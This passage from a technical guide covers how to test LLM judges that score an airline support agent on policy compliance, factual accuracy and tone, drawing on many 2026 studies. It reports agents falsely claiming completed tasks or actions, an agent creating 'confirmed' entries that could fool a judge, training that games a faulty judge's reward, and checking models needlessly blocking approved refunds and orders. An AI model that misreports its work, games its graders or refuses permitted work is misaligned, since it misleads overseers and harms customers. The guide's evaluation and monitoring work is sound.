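Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the older judges, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Youden's J, with sensitivity measured on the 55 correct runs and specificity on the 53 wrong decisions, fell from 0.44 to 0.23 when Im added the policy. These values are for the labelled sample, not all the runs. Still, an airline that tested its judge only on forbidden changes would have chosen the prompt with the policy, despite its lower J.

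*TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests safeguards for agents, gives an example of excessive strictness. A company had already approved a customer's refund, and her profile contained the entry that, under the policy, records a completed review of her claim. A model that checked the agent's actions accepted the entry but still required separate proof of the review. It blocked the refund three times, and the agent eventually transferred the customer to a human. The checking model's prompt can prevent this error by stating which record proves each condition.

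The study's definition of forbidden changes guaranteed that the one-bit rule would catch all 11. In 25 of the 29 wrong decisions the rule missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule also had an advantage over the judges because it used the benchmark's record of whether each task called for a change. An airline has no such record for live traffic unless someone creates it.

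With only 11 cases, a check that missed a quarter of all forbidden changes would still catch all of them about 4% of the time. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. The agents date from April 2025, and newer agents may make different mistakes. All the judges came from OpenAI. The expected outcomes in this family of benchmarks also contain errors, so the judge may have been right in some of its disagreements with the benchmark's scoring.

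GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest judge named in these studies of policy compliance. The contact-centre study described earlier used newer ones, including GPT-6.1-Sol, but had no human labels to compare them with. A late-2026 judge may handle a full policy better. The airline can test this by running one on labelled traces with and without the policy, and counting both false fails and false passes.

### When the agent says it succeeded

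Judges may miss errors in the data partly because they trust the agent's own account. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. Agents such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs on *τ²-Bench*, and 36% of those failures were false successes.

For about 300 of the runs, Advani asked five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification in its prompt. Wording such as "successfully" made the judges more confident that the agent had completed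 the task, whether or not it had.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It learned the wording agents use when they fail on this benchmark, so it may not work as well at an airline. Like Im's comparison, the test relies on the benchmark's expected outcomes, some of which are wrong.

The airline can check such claims more directly. A judge picks out each claim that an action was completed, and a program looks for the matching call in the log.

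### Clauses that don't apply

A judge can also report a breach of a clause that did not apply. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as an airline customer and look for policy breaches by a booking agent. Programs checked 16 of the airline's 20 rules. A judge model checked the other four: mentioning premium options, suggesting a return flight, getting explicit confirmation before changing data, and keeping internal pricing codes secret.

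Two of the researchers then labelled 208 items covering these four rules and disagreed on one item. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs on the other 207.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say compliant | 44 | 121 | 165 |
| People say violating | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| Total | 48 | 159 | 207 |

The judge agreed with the people on 39.6% of the items, for a kappa of 0.084. Its specificity was 0.90, but its sensitivity was only 0.27. It had seemed reliable beforehand because repeated calls gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. The paper doesn't name the judge model, so these figures show the risk of using an untested judge but can't be used to assess any particular model.

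The judge did worst on the confirmation rule, where the human reviewers rejected every violation it reported. The rule probably didn't apply in those cases, because the agent mostly searched for flights and rarely changed anything. In one evaluation it made 461 searches, six holds and three bookings. But the judge had to label a given stretch of conversation "violation" or "no violation", and couldn't mark the rule as not applicable. A coded check avoids this mistake by looking for a data change first and then for a confirmation before it.

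The false alarms also affected training, because the model playing the customer was rewarded for provoking violations. In one version, the number of confirmation breaches the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 during training, but the coded check confirmed none of them. An airline that uses a judge's scores to improve its agent could have the opposite problem, because the agent could learn to get high scores without following the policy.

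Mishra and colleagues rescored their results with coded checks for all 20 rules. They acknowledge that these checks may miss violations that depend on meaning.

### Breaches behind a correct final state

An agent can skip a required check and still leave the database in the right final state. Suppose a customer says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels her ticket without looking up the date. The result is correct if she is telling the truth, but if she is lying, the airline pays a refund it doesn't owe.

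Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, built a program to find such cases. It uses ToolGuard, an existing system in which language models turn a written policy into code that checks each data-changing call. The search works as follows:

1. The program finds a data-changing call in the trace, such as a cancellation.
2. It runs the policy code for that call and notes each fact the code looks up, such as the time of purchase.
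3. It searches the earlier part of the trace for a tool result that gave the agent the same fact. Any tool will do, but the customer's word doesn't count.
4. If it finds no such result and the final state is correct, it records a near miss.

The researchers tested six agents on the 50 airline tasks of a corrected version of *τ²-Bench*, with four runs per task. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed data. The rate was 8.6% for GPT-oss-120b, 14.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.3% for GPT-5 Chat.

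One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs to test the program. It found every near miss, whether Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.1-Codex had written its search code. The Claude version raised no false alarms, but about 60% of the GPT version's flags were wrong. The Claude version's perfect result is based on only about 28 near misses, and the researchers used the same runs to choose between the two versions.

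The rate also depends on which checks count as required. The check that agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status before moving a customer to it, which used a tool the researchers had added to the benchmark.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) used a similar measure but counted individual changes instead of whole runs. In successful runs, a standard agent made 25.4% of airline changes and 47.6% of retail changes without a required lookup beforehand. A system that guides the agent through the workflow reduced these figures to 15.6% and 34.7%.

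Cao and colleagues looked for a wider range of faults. They had GPT-5 read successful runs on *τ-bench* together with the policy and the expected outcome. GPT-5 found at least one fault in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the agent. The faults included unanswered questions and ignored preferences as well as policy breaches, which partly explains why the figures are so much higher than the near-miss rates. The figures also depend on GPT-5's judgment, and Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 can be too strict on compliant turns.

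Skipped checks may account for some of the 40 correct runs that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as failures when it had the policy. Im's annotators judged compliance on the final state and forgave mistakes that the agent corrected along the way. A judge with the full policy could reasonably have failed a run for a skipped lookup or confirmation. The annotators and the judge need the same definition of compliance, or the measured error rate will include cases where they disagreed only because their definitions differed. The airline can avoid this by keeping separate labels for "the final state is allowed" and "the agent made the required checks".

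### Dividing the work between programs and a judge

Im recommends turning each clause into a check on individual events in the trace and setting apart whatever remains open to interpretation. For the cancellation clause, the program could work like this, stopping at the first line that applies:

```
For each booking the agent cancelled:
    customer had flown part of the trip        -> FAIL
    customer booked within the last 24 hours   -> PASS
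    airline had cancelled the flight           -> PASS
    ticket was in business class               -> PASS
    customer had no travel insurance           -> FAIL
    otherwise, ask the judge:
        Did the customer give a health or weather reason?
        yes -> PASS    no -> FAIL    unclear -> UNCLEAR
```

If the agent cancels our customer's economy ticket, the program reaches the line that checks for insurance and fails the trace without asking the judge. Suppose another customer has an economy ticket with insurance, and she writes that her son has a fever and his doctor has told him not to fly. The program then reaches the last step and asks the judge one short question.

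Writing the program also exposes gaps in the policy, such as the one about upgraded tickets, and the person responsible for the policy should fill them.

Other clauses divide in different places:

| Clause | What the program checks | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Get an explicit yes before a change | Whether the agent changed anything, and which messages came before | Whether the agent listed the details and the customer agreed to them |
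| Hand partly flown trips to a human | Whether the customer had flown, and whether the agent transferred her | Whether she was asking to cancel |
| Add no insurance after the purchase | Whether the agent added any | Whether the agent told her that she could |

Coded checks need testing too, as the GPT-5.1-Codex version of the near-miss program shows. A few edited traces for each clause will reveal many of the errors. For the 24-hour condition, the traces should include one where the customer and the airline are in different time zones.

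The judge and the program also need complete evidence. One of Im's safeguards had GPT-4.1-mini check each change before the agent made it. In one retail run, the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The software had given it only the first 800 characters of each tool result, and the status began at character 950.

Checking actions one at a time can miss violations of a limit on their total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. If the airline allowed at most $100 in compensation per booking, an agent could offer $80 twice, and each offer would pass. The program therefore has to add up the offers, including any from earlier conversations about the same booking.

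When the airline combines the results, it normally fails a trace if any clause is marked as broken, so false fails accumulate. If a judge checks ten clauses and wrongly fails 3% of compliant traces on each, independently, it will fail about 26% of fully compliant traces. If error-free code checks seven of those clauses instead, the figure drops to about 9%. The airline should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each remaining clause, since one badly judged clause can account for most of the false fails.

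Each clause also needs "not applicable" as a possible result, and its pass rate should cover only the traces where it applied. If 10 out of 1,000 customers ask to cancel a partly flown trip and the agent mishandles five of those requests, the pass rate for the clause on such cancellations is 50%. Counting the other 990 traces as passes would make it 99.5%.

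## Scoring factual accuracy

An agent can follow the policy and still tell a customer something false. Suppose a customer asks what a checked bag costs. The agent looks at the airline's help page and replies, "$35." Someone who wants to know whether this reply is accurate could ask three different questions:

- Does the reply match the reference answer? The case comes from last year, when the fee was $30, so it doesn't.
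- Do the documents and tool results that the agent had support the reply? The fee on the help page is $35, so they do.
- Is the reply true? The airline raised the fee to $40 this morning and nobody has updated the help page, so it isn't.

A reply of "$30" would pass only the first check, and "$40" only the third. In this case the agent answered correctly, but the airline has to update its golden set and its help page.

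The most useful question for grading an agent is usually whether the trace supports its reply, because a judge can answer that from the trace. An agent that correctly guessed a $40 fee without looking it up should fail this check, since its next guess may be wrong. Checking whether a reply is true requires information from outside the trace, such as the current fee table. Comparing the reply with a reference works well when a question has one stable answer.

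A judge can't check whether a source supports a claim without seeing the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 check claims with and without the source document. Without it, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing) was between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795.

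In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its passages didn't contain the answer. A judge that was given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a price range per square foot. An airline's agent could make the same mistake by telling a customer that it has no information about a fee that is on the page it just opened.

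### Checking a reply claim by claim

A single reply can contain both true and false statements, so many checkers grade each statement separately. According to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) split long answers into small facts and checked each one against a knowledge source. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a search engine to find the evidence. For a support agent, the procedure looks like this:

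1. A model splits the reply into claims. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tells it to divide a sentence whenever the parts could receive different labels, and to keep dates, quantities and negations.
2. A program or model finds the evidence for each claim among the policy, the documents and the tool results.
3. A judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the evidence neither confirms the claim nor conflicts with it.
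4. A program computes the share of supported claims:

support score = supported claims / all claims

Suppose our economy-ticket customer asks to cancel, and the agent replies, "You booked six days ago and don't have travel insurance, so I can't cancel your ticket. You can still add insurance for $25."

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She booked six days ago | Booking data | Supported |
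| She has no travel insurance | Booking data | Supported |
| The agent can't cancel her ticket | Policy and booking data | Supported |
| She can still add insurance | The policy forbids it after the purchase | Contradicted |
| Insurance costs $25 | None found | Unsupported |

The support score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the agent had also correctly mentioned her name, destination and flight number, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75, but she would still have been misled about the insurance. *EvoTrustRAG* therefore also counts how many answers contain at least one contradicted or unsupported claim. An airline could fail any reply with a contradicted claim and have someone check any unsupported claims, because the second step may have missed the evidence for them.

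Average accuracy over all claims can also hide where a checker is weak. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading social media posts in Japan. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

Splitting the reply into claims seems to cause few errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented the answer, though 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Such claims could be more common in support conversations, where "it" may refer to something the customer wrote three messages earlier, so the model that splits the reply should receive the whole conversation.

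A judge's accuracy also depends on finding the right evidence. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each reported error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

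### Measuring what the reply leaves out

If the agent had written only "I can't cancel your ticket", its support score would have been 1/1. The customer wouldn't have learned that she could move to another flight instead. To catch omissions, the airline needs a list of facts that the reply should contain and a second measure:

coverage = required facts stated / all required facts

Suppose the airline requires the agent to tell her that it can't cancel the ticket, why it can't, and that she can change her flight. The longer reply covers two of the three facts and the shorter one covers one.

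*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measures coverage by splitting an expert-checked reference answer into separate assertions. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then vote on whether the system's output contains each one. The judges only compare two texts, so they don't need the source document. But this check ignores anything the output adds, so invented facts don't lower the coverage score.

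*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of check. For questions about images, people list the essential facts, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. For questions about documents, judges also reject evasive answers. For example, if the question is why a company's revenue fell, they reject an answer that says only that the company "faced challenges in Q3", even though the document supports that statement.

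### How accurate the checkers are

Cheng and colleagues also tested judges on 320 replies that people had rated. The document supported every claim that needed support in 252 of the replies, but not in the other 68. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Supported replies passed (of 252) | Unsupported replies failed (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
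| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9% | 249 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 183 | 46 |
| A program that passes everything | 78.8% | 252 | 0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three judges but missed 58 of the 68 bad replies. GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy and the highest Youden's J, at 0.40. Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for their benchmark, using a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad replies.

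More recently, in November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson (*GauntletScore*, 2026) ran their company's checker on all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled claims that Kumar and colleagues used in the comparison above. The checker's balanced accuracy averaged 79.5%, level with the best published system, nimble-v4-max. Across the collection's 11 datasets, it ranged from 60% on ExpertQA to 91% on REVEAL, so an airline can't assume that a checker will reach 79.5% on its own replies.

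GauntletScore combines two fast decision models with a slower frontier model. Each decision model alone accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. False fails accumulate across claims, as they do across policy clauses. If such a model checked a reply with five supported claims, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim 44% of the time. When both decision models were confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims.

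On long news articles with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore, which splits claims into parts, beat its two decision models by 9 and 11 points. But the reported averages imply that the frontier model, given each summary whole, came within about two points of GauntletScore on a small sample. With a strong judge, splitting may help more with locating errors than with accuracy.

Newer agents still need these checks. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported information to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their document summaries. The rate for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was 5.6%.

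### Actions that the agent only claims to have taken

Agents also make claims about their own work, such as "I've cancelled your booking and refunded $420." As in "Scoring policy compliance", a judge can list these claims and a program can look for the matching tool calls. The program should also check that each tool reported success and that the booking and amount match the claim. These checks catch what *HINTBench* (2026) calls a "state false report". For example, a tool uploads three files and fails on two, but the agent reports that it uploaded all five. *HINTBench* labels the failed action and the false report separately, so an agent that admits the failure is not also marked as misreporting it. The judge should list promises too, because Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes got the customer's confirmation, committed to an action and then never made the call.

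In the airline tests, a GPT-5 judge found that the agent's claims about its actions matched the log in 96% of runs with Kimi-K2-Thinking, 93% with GPT-5 and 79% with Mistral-Large-3. People later reviewed 131 successful airline runs in which the judge had found a fault, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of these findings for each agent. Most of the faults the judge reported were therefore real, but the review did not measure how many it missed.

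False reports of success may make up a smaller share of failures when the customer can check the result. In the runs that Advani studied, they made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only set of tasks that allowed this, so something else about telecom support may explain the gap.

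A judge may do better when it sees the resulting state as well as the agent's account. *RUIBench* (2026) tests coding agents that control robots. Claude Code falsely claimed that the task was complete at the end of 82% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 71% of its own. The agents had usually made these claims without taking another look. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images the agents had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

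A judge shouldn't count evidence the agent created as support for the agent's claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never verified a flight booking but added two flights to the user's calendar with the status "confirmed". A judge that accepted those calendar entries as evidence would find support for the agent's claim that the flights were confirmed. The airline should use the booking system's record instead.

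### Misread results and false reasons

An agent can also call the right tool and misread the result. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) gives an example from a system of agents that monitors industrial equipment. A user asked whether the water flow in a chiller had shown any anomalies. The detection tool returned nothing, but the final answer was "Yes, anomalies were detected." An airline's agent might treat an empty result from a failed seat search as proof that a flight is full. The judge needs to know what an empty result means for each tool, and it's better if a tool returns an explicit error when it fails.

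Some misreadings are arithmetic. Mistral-Large-3 made errors when calculating refunds in the tests by Cao and colleagues. A program can recompute such totals.

A correct answer can also rest on a false step. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models sometimes gave a correct answer with the wrong date. Suppose the airline's agent cancels a business-class ticket and tells the customer that she qualifies because she booked this morning, when she booked last week and qualifies because of her ticket class. The cancellation is right, so a comparison with the expected outcome would pass it. But she might conclude that the ticket class doesn't matter and buy economy next time. Claim-by-claim checking catches the false reason if it appears in the reply. If it appears only in the agent's notes or tool calls, the judge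 has to check those too.

### Trajel: a judge and people on the same traces

The chiller example comes from Trajel, a dataset of 225 traces that Badave and colleagues collected from six models working on 42 industrial tasks. A judge and a human reviewer looked for hallucinations in each trace, a term that here covers invented facts, faulty reasoning and skipped steps. Both gave an overall verdict on 224 traces:

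| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds no hallucination | 35 | 36 | 71 |
| Person finds a hallucination | 12 | 141 | 153 |
| Total | 47 | 177 | 224 |

The judge and the reviewer agreed on 78.6% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.456. The judge failed 141 of the 153 traces with a hallucination, a specificity of 0.92 when acceptable traces are the positive class. (Badave and colleagues count hallucinations as the positive class, so they report this figure as recall, or sensitivity.) But the judge passed only 35 of the 71 traces in which the reviewer found nothing wrong, a sensitivity of 0.49, partly because it sometimes treated an agent's accurate report of a tool error as an invented fact.

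These error rates would be a serious problem for an agent that is usually right. If 5% of an airline's traces contained a hallucination, the same judge would fail about 528 of every 1,000 traces, but only 46 of the failed traces would contain one.

Agreement also depended on the type of hallucination. The counts in this table cover all 225 traces, and a trace can have more than one type.

| Type | What the agent did | Both found it | Judge only | Person only | Kappa |
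|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Acted outside its role | 33 | 9 | 16 | 0.656 |
| Procedural | Skipped a required step or claimed one it hadn't taken | 78 | 26 | 17 | 0.613 |
| Factual | Contradicted the data | 50 | 24 | 15 | 0.595 |
| Logical | Drew a conclusion that didn't follow | 4 | 6 | 17 | 0.211 |
| Referential | Referred to an earlier result or object that didn't exist | 3 | 7 | 14 | 0.176 |

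The judge found 78 of the 95 procedural hallucinations that the reviewers found, but only 4 of the 21 logical and 3 of the 17 referential ones. Badave and colleagues explain that detecting the last two types requires comparing several steps of the trace.

The judge's prompt may be another reason. It has places for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate place for tool results. Without them, a judge can't tell whether an earlier result existed. The prompt also defines some types differently from the paper. For example, it describes a scope error as answering a different question, whereas the paper defines it as an agent exceeding its role.

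The human labels are uncertain too. The paper describes the reviewers as blind to the judge's verdicts, but also reports that each reviewer's file contained the verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first. This may have inflated the agreement between the reviewers and the judge. The paper doesn't report how well two people agree on the same trace. It also doesn't name the judge model, so its figures can't be compared with those for a newer judge. For an airline, the useful part is the method of measuring agreement separately for each type of error.

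### References that have gone out of date

Old cases add another source of error, because a reference answer that was right when the airline closed the case may be wrong now. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular sets of factual questions. Among questions whose answers change over time, 24% to 64% of the reference answers were outdated by July 2025. In one set, the reference answer for the world's most populous country was still China, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong against the old reference on 17% to 24% of these questions. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the current answers came from an automatic search that was right about 90% of the time.

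If last year's reference answer for the customer's baggage fee question is $30 and today's help page lists $35, a new agent that reads the page and replies "$35" will fail. Correct answers can also fail when the airline uses old traces to test a judge. The old agent's "$30" was correct at the time, but a judge given today's page will mark it as contradicted.

To avoid both errors, the airline should store the policy version, help page, fee table and tool results as they stood on the date of the case. During a test, the agent's tools return the stored versions, and the judge sees them too. Agents will probably follow an old document if they receive one. When Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the old passages that came with one set of questions, its answers matched the outdated references more often than the current facts. Without the passages, its answers matched the current facts slightly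 more often.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem in their search benchmark by keeping only questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years. An airline can't do that, because many of its customers ask about fees and schedules.

Stored sources show whether the agent used its information correctly, but not whether today's help page is right. Someone has to check the live pages against the current fee table. If each case also lists the documents its reference answer depends on, the airline can find every case that a new baggage fee affects and decide whether to update it or keep it with its old sources.

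## Scoring tone and quality of service

A grader can usually settle a question about compliance or accuracy by checking the policy or the data, but tone often has no single right answer. Suppose the agent correctly refuses to cancel our customer's economy ticket. It could write, "Cancellation denied. Your ticket does not qualify," or "I'm sorry your plans fell through. I can't cancel this ticket, because you booked it six days ago without insurance, but I can look for another flight." Both replies are true and follow the policy. Most people would prefer the longer one, but they might disagree about a version that apologises twice or adds an emoji.

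Ratings of tone also depend on who gives them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a group of paid online workers and three language models rated the support on 21 questions. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a near miss on a rating scale as partial agreement. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the online workers and the experts' median rating.

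The workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts found it dismissive, but one worker thought it validated the other person's emotions.

Some of the people who received support had also rated it. Their ratings had a median kappa of 0.11 with the experts' and 0.33 with the workers'. The workers may have understood the recipients better, or workers and recipients may both have rated generously out of politeness. Either way, an expert's rating can't replace the customer's reaction. The airline needs expert labels to test whether a judge applies its service standards, and customers' reactions, such as satisfaction scores in live tests, to find out whether those standards are good. But a customer's score mixes tone with outcome, since someone who wanted a refund may give one star to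 a kind refusal.

### Turning "be empathetic" into observable criteria

To score an agent on "be empathetic", the judge has to guess what the agent meant and how the customer felt. Questions about visible behaviour are easier to answer. In the study by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, experts agreed more on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more (median kappa 0.69) than on whether the supporter had shown understanding (kappa 0.43). On the first question, Gemini's kappa with the experts' median rating was 0.86.

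Gemini did worst on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, with a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for the experts. That result comes from only 50 conversations, but an airline would want its judge to catch this fault, so the airline should test the judge on it separately.

Labels can also depend on facts that the judge never sees. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a judge that sorts remarks by politeness strategy. The judge matched the human label on 91% of 43 remarks on which two researchers had agreed, but on only 70% of remarks in another dataset. There it recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. That dataset's annotators knew what each speaker privately thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism when the speaker had rated the performance 0 out of 3. Airline annotators should therefore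 base their tone labels only on the trace.

For the airline, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Question for the judge | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the problem | Does the agent mention what went wrong for this particular customer? | "Sorry for any inconvenience." |
| Does not blame the customer | Does any message suggest that the problem is her fault? | "You should have bought insurance." |
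| States the next step | Does the agent say what she or the airline can do now? | "I can't cancel this ticket." |
| Respects her time | Does the agent ask only for information that it needs and doesn't have? | A second request for her booking number |

The last criterion matters because a polite agent can still give poor service. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hotel guest whose online reservation had vanished and who wanted to know why. The agent, GPT-5, courteously asked which card he had used, what room he had chosen, how often he had clicked "Pay now" and what the subtotal was. When he objected to the long exchange, it asked him another question.

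A reply can pass all four checks and still sound cold, and an agent trained on the checks may learn to recite an acknowledgement in every conversation. Annotators should also give each trace an overall rating for service. If traces that pass every check often get low ratings, the checks are incomplete.

Code can check some aspects of tone. Korean, for example, marks levels of politeness in its verb endings. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *LoCar* that judges confused two neighbouring levels when grading in-car assistants. Adding a program that checks the ending of each sentence raised agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. An airline could do the same for formal and informal address in German or French.

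### Rating replies or comparing them in pairs

For qualities that remain a matter of degree, such as warmth, the judge can rate each reply or choose the better of two. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, tried both on replies to bank customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 6,000 replies from each of 12 models, and three people rated 500 from each of eight. These are the average scores for "tone and clarity", from 1 to 5:

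| Model that wrote the replies | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.72 | 4.38 | −0.34 |
| Virtuoso-Large | 4.64 | 4.20 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 4.29 | 4.11 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.25 | 4.10 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 4.23 | 4.07 | −0.16 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 4.22 | 4.03 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.97 | 2.60 | −0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.97 | 2.72 | −0.25 |

The judge ranked the models almost as the people did, swapping only the bottom two, which the people had rated practically equal, but it scored every model lower than they did. The comparison isn't exact, because the samples differed in size and only the judge was given a reference reply.

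For the pairwise test, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the better overall reply in 1,000 pairs for each combination of models. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a model won only if the judge chose its reply both times. Pairwise comparison can reveal a preference that ratings don't show. Qwen-3-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash had nearly the same average rating over all criteria (3.74 and 3.77), but Qwen won 55.8% of their pairs and Gemini won 26.6%.

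The two methods can also contradict each other. LLaMA-3.2-1B was rated much lower on average than Qwen-3-1.7B (2.76 compared with 3.48), yet it won more of its pairs against Gemini (38.6% compared with 33.5%). The judge models also differed, and people rated neither of these small models, so the data can't show which method was right.

Pairwise comparison suits an airline that wants to know which of two agent versions writes the better next message to the same customer. It is harder to use on whole conversations, because the customer's messages differ from one conversation to the other. It also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough, since one reply wins even when both are rude. For a monthly report or a minimum standard, the airline needs yes/no criteria or ratings.

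### How people and judges graded complaints

The most detailed evidence on service quality comes from ServiceBench, the benchmark by Ng and colleagues. It contains 2,500 complaint scenarios based on public exchanges between customers and companies such as airlines, hotels and shops. A simulated customer reveals the details gradually, and a judge then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of fairness taken from research on customer complaints:

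- Interactional justice is how the agent treats the customer. The judge's prompt asks for specific attention to her concern and tells the judge not to reward politeness, fluency or generosity by themselves.
- Procedural justice is whether the process is clear and credible, including what the agent knows, what remains uncertain and what will happen next.
- Distributive justice is whether the outcome is proportionate to the problem. An agent can refuse an unreasonable demand and still score well.

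To test the judges, three people scored 200 of the conversations with the same rubric. The Spearman (rank) correlation between pairs of scorers averaged 0.808 for interactional justice, 0.825 for procedural justice and 0.772 for distributive justice, so people can agree fairly well on service quality when the rubric is specific. Ng and colleagues then compared five judges with the people's combined scores. Each table cell gives the Spearman correlation followed by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the people's.

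| Judge | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.55 |

GPT-5 seems to agree with the people slightly less well than they agree with each other. Its correlations with their average score are about as high as those between individual people, but an average is less noisy than one person's scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A fourth person who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed among themselves would have a correlation of roughly 0.84 to 0.88 with their average, slightly above GPT-5's. All five model judges are old by late-2026 standards.

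Another measure was whether the simulated customers accepted the outcome. In the airline scenarios, the agent built on Llama 3.3 70B had a lower average justice score than the one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.42 vs. 2.65), but its customers accepted the outcome more often (71% vs. 61%).

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

On interactional justice, Llama 3.3 70B ordered the conversations nearly as well as GPT-5 did, but its average error was twice as large. This can happen because a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. Suppose people score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error is one point. If the airline counts a score of 4 or higher as good service, two replies pass on the judge's scores but only one passes on the people's.

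A judge can also have a small error and still be unable to tell good replies from bad ones. If people score five replies 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that gives every reply a 3 has a mean absolute error of only 0.4, about the same as GPT-5's in the complaint study.

How high a judge scores overall matters when agents must reach a passing score. Four judges scored the same seven complaint agents, and all put the same four at the top in the same order. But if a company had required an average score of 4, three agents would have passed with Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-32B as the judge, and none with GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

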